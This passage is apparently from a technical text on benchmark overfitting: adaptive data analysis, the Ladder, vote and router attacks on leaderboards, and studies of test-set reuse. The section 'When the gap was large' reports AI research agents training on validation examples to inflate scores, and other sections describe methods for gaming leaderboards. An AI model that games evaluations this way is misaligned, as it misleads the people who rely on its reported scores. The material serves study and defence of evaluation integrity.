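Each of the 100 original scores is fairly accurate, with a typical error of 1.6 points. The vote scores so well because it combines 100 small accidental advantages on the same questions, and it requires only one adaptive submission.

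When k is small compared with n, the vote's inflation is about 0.32√(k/n). Keeping it below 2 points would take about 250 questions for every set submitted, or 25,000 questions for 100 sets and 250,000 for 1,000. Under the earlier formula for fixed candidates, about 10,400 tasks were enough to guarantee the same tolerance for 100 candidates, and about 13,200 for 1,000.

The attack can also lower true performance. The vote from 1,000 sets scores 79%, so it will almost certainly outscore a real model whose true performance is 70%. A developer who then chooses the vote loses 20 points of true performance.

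Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop the attack, since a program can generate a coin flip from the text of each question it receives. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000, unknown to the attacker, counted towards the public leaderboard. The final vote had an inflated score on those 4,000 and stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, gives no protection, because the attack works as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, or 1.6 percentage points in this simulation.

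### What adaptive data analysis guarantees

*Adaptive data analysis* is the theory of how to get reliable answers from reused data when each question depends on earlier answers. Its systematic study began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). The paper considers an analyst who makes *statistical queries*, which are requests for the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1. True performance is such an average, because the function can be a model's score on a task.

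Their paper includes an example much like the vote. An analyst has n samples of d unrelated measurements, all noise. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, flips the sign of those with negative averages, and adds them all up. The sum appears to show a pattern of average strength √(2/π) × √(d/n), which is the earlier 0.8√(k/n) with d in place of k, although the population has no pattern.

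Dwork and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to answer m queries to within a tolerance τ. The table gives the order of growth.

| How the evaluator answers | Tasks needed for m queries |
|---|---|
| Plain averages, queries fixed in advance | log m / τ² |
| Plain averages, adaptive queries | proportional to m in the worst case |
| Averages with random noise added | √m (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) |
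| A much slower method | log m × log X / τ⁴, where X is the number of possible tasks |
| A method for at most r rounds of adaptivity | r log m / τ² |

These results show how the requirement grows but omit constant factors, so they don't determine how many queries a benchmark of 500 tasks can safely support.

Adding noise to the evaluator's scores helps because it can give them *differential privacy*, a property that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm has this property if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. If the noisy scores have it with respect to the tasks, the developer's next candidate does too, because the developer computed it from those scores. Such a candidate can't fit particular tasks closely, so its average on the sample must be near its true performance.

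Noise weakens the vote in this way. In the example with 100 sets and 1,000 questions, suppose the evaluator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, three times the standard error, to every score. The developer will often reverse the wrong sets, and the vote's score falls from 60% to about 53%. But the noise also raises the typical error of each reported score from 1.6 points to 5.

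The slower method needs far fewer tasks when m is large, but its running time is exponential in the number of attributes that describe a task. This seems unavoidable, because Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries. The noise method reaches that limit, apart from logarithmic factors.

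The method for r rounds is closest to what a careful developer might do. Candidates in the same round don't depend on each other's scores, so a developer who tests 100 prompts, studies the results and then writes 100 more has used two rounds. The method divides the tasks into several sets, reports scores from one set and checks them against a reserve. It moves to a fresh set only when the reported scores differ too much from those on the reserve. A search that adapts but doesn't overfit therefore uses up few tasks.

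In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues apply this idea to a developer who has a set of development tasks and a set of held-out tasks. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's averages on the two sets. If the averages are close, the developer learns only that, which is one bit of information. Otherwise the algorithm returns a noisy score. With n held-out tasks, it can answer a number of checks exponential in n, provided the developer overfits no more than about n² times.

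### The Ladder

A developer choosing a model doesn't need an accurate score for every failed experiment. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate. The evaluator first chooses a step size, say 5 points, and then does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its score on the hidden sample without showing it to anyone.
2. Compare it with the best score released so far.
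3. If the new score is higher by more than the step size, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step size, and treat it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the board shows 60%, a submission that scores 63% leaves it unchanged. One that scores 66.2% raises it to 65%.

The proof that this works counts the possible candidates, as in the argument about 501ᵏ prompts. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step size η the board can rise only about 1/η times. To write down everything the developer has learned after k submissions, it is enough to list when the board rose and what it then showed. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

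(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

For 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 points, the Ladder's replies take about 360 bits to record, whereas exact scores on 1,000 tasks would take up to 10,000. More importantly, doubling the number of submissions adds only 22 bits in total with the Ladder, while each further exact score adds up to 10 bits. The number of possible candidates is at most 2 to the power of the number of bits, and Hoeffding's inequality covers all of them at once. The number of tasks needed is therefore again proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

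The constants are large, so with a step of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, the proof requires about 50,000 tasks to guarantee with 95% confidence that the best score is within 10 points of the truth. A million submissions would need only about 81,000 tasks. If the evaluator released exact scores, limiting the vote's inflation to 10 points would take about 10 tasks per submission, or 10 million tasks for a million submissions.

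A large step reveals less but makes the released scores coarser. The best compromise gives an error of order (log k / n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order √(log k / n), even for fixed candidates. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) narrowed this gap by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks as n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3). With ten times as many tasks, the error falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the original Ladder and 3.2 for the ordinary standard error. Hardt also points out that tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training both fit the Ladder's framework, since each keeps the best model found so far.

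Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size. It compares a submission with the previous best task by task and releases a new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. They adapted the attack to this version by combining only the sets that raised the best score, because the attacker learns nothing about the others. Among 100 random sets, only about five beat every earlier set, even without a minimum step. In their simulation, the final vote's score was inflated no more than one would expect from the best of k random sets.

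The Ladder also hides small but real improvements. The median rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. The self-adjusting version would show that gain only if the old and new models had different results on fewer than 16 tasks. This did little harm in one Kaggle competition, where the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard from its 1,785 valid submissions.

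The simplest way to build a full leaderboard is to run one Ladder for each team, but a team with several accounts would get several Ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of tasks needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt's other design runs one Ladder for each position in the ranking, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

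Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why heavily used test sets don't always give misleading scores. A developer who ignores small changes in score and acts only on clear improvements over the previous best is effectively running the Ladder, even if the evaluator releases exact scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, have since tried a stricter version on AI research agents, which learn only whether each model beat the previous best.

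### Several criteria and several winners

A developer who acts only on clear improvements learns a limited amount, because a single ranking can have only so many of them. But language-model benchmarks often report separate results for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, and users weight them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that separate results with different weightings can remove most of the Ladder's protection.

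In their setting, a benchmark has d criteria, and each submission has a *profile*, a list of its d average losses (lower is better). In every round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses a weighting of the criteria. The evaluator then estimates the lowest weighted loss of any model submitted so far. The developer and the user can both base their choices on everything the evaluator has already released. With one fixed weighting, this is the original leaderboard problem. When users can choose any weighting, a submission that would not set a record under the fixed weighting can still be the best under another, and the evaluator's answer then reveals something about it.

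Allouah and Duchi measure this with *frontier capacity*, the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each profile beats all earlier ones by at least γ under some allowed weighting of the criteria.

| Submission | Loss on criterion A | Loss on criterion B | Equal weights | All weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

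With equal weights, the second submission beats the first by 0.1, but the third doesn't set a new best score. With all the weight on B, the third beats the best earlier submission by 0.3. Each submission after the first therefore beats all earlier ones by at least 0.1 under some weighting.

If all users weight the criteria the same way, the capacity is about 1/γ, as in the Ladder, because each new record must raise the best score by at least the margin γ and the range of scores is limited. If users can rank models on any one of the d criteria but can't combine them, the capacity is at most 1 + d/γ, which is 101 for ten criteria and a margin of 0.1. If they can combine the criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with d. A number of criteria proportional to log k is then enough for each of k submissions in a row to become the best for some user.

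The main theorem gives the number of tasks needed to achieve a fixed, small error and failure probability. If the number of criteria, d, is fixed, this requirement is of order log k. The number of extra tasks needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with d. Once d exceeds a constant times log k, the requirement levels off at order √k, which is as many tasks as it would take to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies log k by 1.7 and √k by 10. The √k requirement also depends on the evaluator adding carefully chosen noise to the scores. With exact scores, the requirement can be proportional to k, as it was for the vote.

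Allouah and Duchi prove that √k tasks are necessary by showing how to use such a leaderboard to answer any adaptive query. The analyst starts with a long sequence of profiles, each of which is best by a clear margin under its own weighting. For each query, the analyst takes the next profile and shifts all its losses slightly, by an amount that depends on the queried quantity. The shift is too small to change which profile is best, so the reported best loss reveals the quantity's average. Steinke and Ullman had already shown that answering k such queries requires at least order √k samples.

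Less detailed feedback doesn't necessarily help. The same lower bound applies when the evaluator reports only which model is approximately the best, because the analyst can compare each query with a series of thresholds to narrow down the answer. It also applies if the evaluator fixes all the weightings before the search begins.

The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't determine exactly where the change happens. The 500 coding tasks in the running example come from 12 projects, so a leaderboard could report 12 criteria. The natural logarithm of 100,000 submissions is about 11.5, but without the constant we can't tell which side of the change 12 criteria fall on.

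Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to this setting. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a new profile only if it is clearly better under some allowed weighting, and it adds noise to this decision and the released profile. If it checked only the current user's weighting, it could discard a model that would be better for a later user. Suppose the best profile so far has losses of 0 and 1 on two criteria, and a model with losses of 1 and 0 arrives while the user cares only about the first criterion. The new model is worse for that user, but better for a later user who cares only about the second. Frontier capacity limits how many profiles the evaluator releases, which is why the method needs few tasks when there are few criteria and many when there are more.

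### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Random guesses can't repair a program, so the vote among random answers doesn't directly threaten a coding benchmark. Allouah and Duchi instead built random *routers*, each of which uses a random rule to send each prompt to one of two language models. A majority vote of routers then decides which model answers each prompt. Because they had records of how both models did on every task, they could score thousands of routers without running either model again.

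The experiments used two versions of HELM, a standard set of language-model evaluations; LiveBench, which regularly refreshes its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Some tasks were reserved for choosing the pair of models, which needed complementary strengths. Each of 250 trials randomly divided the remaining tasks into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set. The attacker submitted up to 32,768 models in all (2,048 for LiveBench), and only the final submission depended on earlier results.

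They compared two kinds of feedback. With *scalar feedback*, the attacker saw a new average score only if that score beat every earlier one. With *Pareto feedback*, the attacker saw a router's profile unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker never saw the tasks themselves, and access to them would have given it even more information.

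The first measure in the table is the largest gap during a trial between the best score released from the reused set and the best score on the held-out set. The figures are 90th percentiles, so the gap was smaller in nine trials out of ten. The second measure is the share of trials with a *false winner*, a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

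| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused tasks | Gap with Pareto feedback, in points | Gap with scalar feedback, in points | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
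| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router didn't rank first on the held-out tasks in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the additional Pareto feedback improved the router's average rank on the reused tasks from 3.2 to 1.3, but its average rank on the held-out tasks was 5.7 with either kind of feedback.

The difference in feedback is clearest on HELM Lite. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw the profiles of about 13,000 random routers on average. With scalar feedback, it hardly ever saw a new record, because the best real models already scored higher than almost any random router. The gap was still 2 points, even though the attacker had almost nothing to learn from. Part of every gap in the table must therefore come from ordinary sampling error, some of it in the held-out set, and from the usual inflation of a top score. The difference between the gaps under the two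 kinds of feedback is better evidence of what the attack achieved than either gap alone.

Scalar feedback still produced false winners in about half the trials on average and in three quarters on LiveBench. Unlike the Ladder, the rule for releasing scores required no minimum improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points under at least one weighting on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger minimums reduced the rate further but also withheld genuine improvements, which eventually made the released scores less accurate.

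These results demonstrate a weakness that someone could exploit, but Allouah and Duchi are explicit that the results don't show how often it affects ordinary development. Their attacker submitted thousands of random routers and kept whatever happened to score well, whereas most developers make changes they have some reason to expect will help. Real models may also have such similar strengths that few of them rank first under any weighting. Studies of ImageNet and Kaggle competitions have found little overfitting from ordinary reuse, but those benchmarks mostly give a single score. For benchmarks with many criteria, Allouah and Duchi say that researchers would need to trace which comparisons guided later models' development, then check whether the gains persist on fresh tasks.

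## How much overfitting is found in practice

A vote among random answer sets can inflate a sampled score by tens of points, but few developers inflate scores deliberately. They mostly reuse test sets while trying to build better models. Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets for about a decade, and entrants in machine-learning competitions adjust their models to public leaderboards for months. Several groups have measured how much this ordinary reuse inflates scores, and most found little inflation.

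### New images for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and the smaller benchmark CIFAR-10, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the original builders. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Models scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, a drop equivalent to roughly five years of progress, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

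One model's drop in score doesn't show how much is due to an inflated score on the old images and how much to harder new images, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Newer models were developed after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had caused the drops, these models should have lost the most. Because they also have the highest old scores, a graph of new scores against old ones would then have a slope below 1.

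The slopes were 1.11 for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an early method's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. Researchers have probably tuned more on CIFAR-10, because its models take little compute to train, yet its best model lost far less accuracy than the best ImageNet model.

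Harder images can produce a slope above 1 on their own, however, and could hide a little inflation. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(difficulty variance + 1)).

Suppose the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. Then Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which converts an accuracy into standard deviations, falls by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, a fall of 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 85.6% to 73.0% and one of 98.4% to 95.5%, almost exactly the observed scores. Harder images are therefore enough to explain both drops in accuracy.

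The fit is slightly worse on ImageNet. The early neural network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 0.31 on this scale. An equal drop on this scale would take the model with the best old score from 82.9% to about 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. The extra 1.5-point drop could reflect inflation of the old score from years of tuning or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images, and chance could explain part of it.

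The comparison can't detect inflation that is the same for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If tuning had added three points to every old score, the slope would not change. The size of the fall can't establish whether there was such inflation either, because it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the new images. They built three versions of the ImageNet test set from one pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement, which the researchers used for their main results. It was 3.2 points lower on the middle version and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement.

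Kaggle competitions come closer to a clean test because the organisers use the private test data only once, for the final ranking. If they split the public and private data at random, both parts have the same distribution, and the average drop from public to final score measures only how much the public score was inflated. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

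Small test sets may be an exception. Roelofs and colleagues had suggested them as a possible reason for overfitting, according to one of the reviews published with the paper by the NeurIPS 2019 conference. The reviewer asks them to plot overfitting against test set size.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Luck creates smaller score differences between candidates that tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity among 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on only 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on another 4.7%.

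The proof refines the usual method of adding up every candidate's chance of a large gap between its score and its true performance. Suppose two models agree on most tasks and the first model's gap is small. The second model's gap can then be large only if the sample is unusual on the few tasks where the two differ. That is unlikely, so the second model adds little to the total chance of a large gap.

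To cover k candidates, Mania and colleagues pick N representative models, so that each candidate agrees with suitable representatives on at least a share η of tasks. With probability 1 − δ, and provided η is not too close to 1, the largest error is then at most the larger of

√(2 ln(4N/δ) / n) and √(32(1 − η) ln(4k/δ) / n).

The number of candidates appears only in the second expression, where the factor 1 − η reduces its effect. A thousand near-copies of ten models therefore have little more effect than the ten alone. But the constants are large, so the formula improves on Hoeffding's inequality only when η is above about 98%. For this reason, the researchers calculated their guarantee for ImageNet numerically.

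They asked how many models a developer could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% probability. If all the models have an accuracy of 75.6%, the usual method allows 257,397 models. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models allows about four times as many. If some images are also assumed to be easy for every model, and mistakes on the rest to be independent, the number rises to about 100 million. That assumption isn't exactly true of the ImageNet models, which also share mistakes on the harder images.

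Inflation grows so slowly with the number of candidates that a fourfold increase makes little difference to the score. The correlation formula gives a better idea of the effect of similarity. Agreement of 85% instead of 62% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the inflation from choosing among equally good models by a little over a third, since √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63.

ImageNet's size protects it from overfitting more than the similarity between models does. A score of 75.6% on 50,000 images has a standard error of only 0.19 points. The best score among 1,000 equally good, independent models would be inflated by about 0.6 points, and similarity would reduce that to about 0.4. With the running example's 500 coding tasks, the standard error is almost ten times as large. Even with a tolerance of five points instead of one, the usual method can guarantee the scores of only eight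 models that are 79% accurate.

These calculations assume that the developer fixes the candidates in advance. Mania and colleagues also examined models from an automated search that used earlier results to decide what to try next. The 20 highest-scoring models had an average accuracy of 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and agreed on 97.6% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%. The difference again corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' mistakes.

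For adaptive search in general, their theory can reduce the growth of the error from the square root of the number of submissions to the fourth root. But this requires a small set of models that can represent every model the developer might have tried, including those they would have tried if the scores had been different. This condition is hard to check when the developer is a human researcher. Recht and colleagues had proposed two explanations for their results, that the models varied little and that researchers unknowingly follow the Ladder, and found little evidence to favour either.

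### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The history of a benchmark doesn't show how many candidates each developer tried, so Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran hyperparameter searches themselves in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Textbooks forbid tuning them on the test set, but the practice is common, partly because benchmark builders often keep the official test answers secret and researchers use the public validation set as a substitute. For example, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times on the smaller tasks of GLUE, a language benchmark, and kept the model that did best on the development (validation) set.

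Fregonara and colleagues used five benchmarks:

- CIFAR-10
- MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark derived from digit recognition
- MRPC, a part of GLUE in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same
- RTE, also from GLUE, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another
- CoLA, also from GLUE, in which it decides whether a sentence is grammatical

On each benchmark they tested eight model architectures, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random configurations per run, for a total of 36,000 trained models across all benchmarks. In every run they drew a new training set and split the remaining data equally between validation and test sets. The gap they report is the difference in test score between the configuration that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set.

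This gap equals score inflation on average, but only because the halves are the same size. Let v be the winner on the validation half and t the winner on the test half. Write T for a test score and P for true performance. Then

T(t) − T(v) = [T(t) − P(t)] + [P(t) − P(v)] + [P(v) − T(v)].

The first bracket is the inflation of the test-half winner's score. The last bracket averages zero because v was chosen without using the test half. The middle bracket also averages zero when the halves are the same size, because both are then equally good for identifying good configurations. If the validation half were larger, v would tend to be the better model and the gap would understate the inflation, while a larger test half would make the gap overstate it.

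The table shows the gap averaged over the eight architectures. For comparison, the last column shows 2.04 standard errors, the inflation expected if the 30 configurations were equally good and their results independent.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Runs with no gap | Average gap, in points | Equal, independent candidates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
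| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of what equally good, independent candidates would produce. Some configurations are too poor to win by luck, and the good ones probably succeed and fail on many of the same examples. In runs with no gap, the two halves had picked the same configuration 98% of the time on the two image benchmarks and 90% of the time on MRPC.

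Fregonara and colleagues report that the effect is statistically significant on every benchmark, after about 3 configurations on MNIST-1D and the GLUE tasks and about 13 on CIFAR-10. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the configuration chosen on the test half has the highest test score by definition, so the gap can never be negative. Their significance test checks whether tuning on the test half gives a higher test score more than half the time, counting ties as half a win. The result therefore becomes significant once the two halves select different configurations often enough, even if the differences in score are tiny.

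The average gap was smaller than one standard deviation of the variation between runs of the same architecture in 20 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 on RTE and CoLA. Each run used a new test half, and the standard deviations are close to the standard error expected for a test set of that size. On MRPC, for example, they range from 1.21 to 1.41 points, and the standard error is about 1.35. Inflation was therefore usually below one standard error, whereas equally good, independent candidates would have given about two. Averaging over many runs reduces the random variation but not the inflation.

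Tuning every architecture on the test half produced the same ranking as validation tuning on three benchmarks and swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it. That is reasonable for a ranking if everyone tunes equally hard, but not if only some developers tune on the test set. On MRPC, test tuning raised RoBERTa's score from 85.96% to 87.13%, which would put it ahead of DeBERTa, the leader with validation tuning at 86.23%. An evaluator with a fixed pass mark would need to know about the inflation even if everyone's score had risen equally.

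A search over 30 random configurations is also a mild test. If the candidates stayed as similar to one another, increasing the search to 1,000 would multiply the inflation by about 1.6, bringing the MRPC figure to about 2 points. Random search never uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods which do could overfit more. Their experiment also does not measure the effect of many research groups tuning on one test set for years.

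They repeated one experiment with 100 configurations per run, using one of the MNIST-1D architectures. There was no gap in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 in the original experiment. But they also increased the validation and test sets to 10,000 examples each, which makes it more likely that the same configuration scores best on both. The repeat therefore doesn't show what a longer search would do on a small test set.

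### Research agents with short descriptions

An AI research agent can run a much longer adaptive search without human involvement. It writes training code, trains a model, evaluates the result and selects what to try next. Bertran and colleagues used such agents to test another explanation for the lack of overfitting, that successful methods are easy to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate.

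The explanation relies on the same counting argument as the Ladder. If there are M possible descriptions, fixed before anyone draws the n validation tasks, and each leads to one model, then with probability 1 − δ none of the models' scores is further from true performance than

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

It doesn't matter how many models the agent tried on the way to its description.

Bertran and colleagues gave the agents eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and the prediction of human preferences. In the first experiment, an agent received validation scores but couldn't see the validation data. Whenever it found a new best model, another agent condensed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. With 32 tokens, it succeeded for 38 of the 41 models. With a blank prompt,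 fresh agents did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the later improvements were conveyed by the prompt.

The experiment counted as a success if the new model's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original's, in relative terms. If the original accuracy was 94%, a new accuracy of 89.3% would pass, so the experiment could easily miss a point or two of inflation. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation examples, it limits the gap between validation and true accuracy to about 20 points, and it applies to the fresh agent's model, not the original one. The more direct evidence is that the original agents' scores on held-out data stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks.

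The second experiment produced a much tighter guarantee by using the one-bit version of the Ladder, in which the agent learns only whether each submission beat the previous best. The search stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements, and the first submission always counted as an improvement. The agent's information about the validation set at its j-th improvement therefore consists of the positions of the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. The number of possible sequences is

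C(49, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of 49. It is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all seven together, the formula gives limits of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the last. For accuracies far from 50%, a more exact inequality can roughly halve these limits.

On the five classification tasks, the observed differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points, within the limits the procedure guarantees. On all eight tasks, the agents' final models did at least as well on held-out data as those of agents that saw full scores, so seeing the exact scores apparently did not help in these searches. But the validation sets for the classification tasks contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples. With the 500 coding tasks, the same procedure would guarantee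 only that the difference is at most 7.5 points for the first improvement and 14.9 for the seventh.

A language model may also have seen some of the validation data during its original training, which would bypass both restrictions. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually and did worse when the prompts became very short. They suggest checking this with data collected after the model's training.

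### When the gap was large

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation performance above all else and gave them the validation examples with answers. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 agents, for instance, had only 200 validation images, with 10% label noise. Of 102 models that the agents recorded as new bests, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than their held-out result. This is a relative difference, so a model with 60% held-out accuracy would need validation accuracy above 66% to be counted.

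The agents achieved these results by training on the validation examples, which required direct access to the data. This is contamination rather than selection among finished models. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much the instructions or the smaller validation sets contributed. On three of the tasks, however, the researchers changed only the instructions and the agents' access to the data, and the agents still trained on the validation examples.

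Fresh agents prompted with 128-token descriptions failed to match the validation results of any of the 38 overfitted models. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce a result is a useful warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

Selection can distort a ranking even when developers never see the test data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It reports that a small group of companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it studied.

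Chatbot Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which will win. Publishing only the highest of several estimates inflates the published strength, just as it inflates a sampled score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model should win about 64% of its comparisons with a model rated 100 points lower.

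That figure depends on how much the versions' scores vary. The highest of ten independent normal scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain would correspond to a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the company has found a better model. The paper also reports experiments on the live leaderboard in which submitting several versions helped even when the models were identical, so none of that advantage could have come from better performance.

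*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), a large reanalysis described by Bertran and colleagues, found that overfitting during hyperparameter searches was common but usually mild. Occasionally it was bad enough that the selected configuration did worse on new data than a simple default.

### Which conditions make the difference

In the studies of ordinary tuning, the number of tasks accounts for much of the variation in score inflation. In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, the standard error was about nine times as large on RTE as on CIFAR-10, and the inflation was about 15 times as large. On ImageNet, a search that didn't learn from earlier scores would have inflated scores by well under a point, even if it was careless. The lack of visible overfitting on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

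Similarity between candidates matters less, and a developer can't always count on it. Configurations of one architecture are likely to be similar, but models with different strengths are likely to be less so. Allouah and Duchi's attacks, for example, relied on pairs of models with complementary strengths.

How much more searching inflates a score depends on how the developer uses the scores. Testing ten times as many fixed candidates adds little inflation. A search that combines many small accidental gains can add far more, but the research agents didn't search that way when they saw only scores. Even without adaptive search, a model can rank higher because its developer searched more, as could happen on Chatbot Arena or in the comparison between RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

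Training on test examples can inflate scores far more than tuning on test scores. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models on the test examples, the best scores were between 98.9% and 100%. Tuning 30 configurations on test scores achieved at most 9.6% of that possible gain for any architecture.

A developer who tunes on the 500 coding tasks has a small sample but usually compares many similar candidates. If the inflation were the same fraction of what independent candidates would produce as in these experiments, choosing the best of 30 configurations with about 79% accuracy would add roughly 1 to 1.7 points to the score. This is only an extrapolation from image and language classifiers, but even 1 point is more than the 0.8-point median rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

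## When the developer's tasks differ from the evaluator's

Adding tasks doesn't reduce distribution mismatch, which can also change what the developer builds. If a score depends only on Python repairs, the developer has a reason to improve the model's Python but not its Java.

### The developer–evaluator game

Truong and colleagues model this as a game between one developer and one evaluator. A task in their model can be a single question or a whole benchmark, and each has a *social relevance*, its weight in true performance. Neither player knows every task. The developer may know of some that the evaluator doesn't, such as a company's internal safety tests, and there may be others that neither has thought of. The moves come in a fixed order:

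1. The evaluator announces how it will score models, including whether it will draw the tasks at random.
2. The developer, knowing these rules, chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer's payoff is the published score, and the evaluator's payoff is true performance.

If the draw is random, the developer has to guess which tasks will come up. Let b(f) be the probability that the developer's belief assigns to task f. The developer wants the model with the highest average score under b, but can only estimate that average from n tasks of its own. If d(f) is the probability of drawing task f into the developer's own sample, the developer maximises

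(1/n) Σ [b(fᵢ)/d(fᵢ)] × (score on fᵢ).

The weights correct for the difference between the developer's sample and the expected test. If 40% of the developer's tasks are in Java but the developer expects Java to make up only 20% of the test, each Java task gets a weight of one half. The weighted score, averaged over many possible samples, equals the expected test score.

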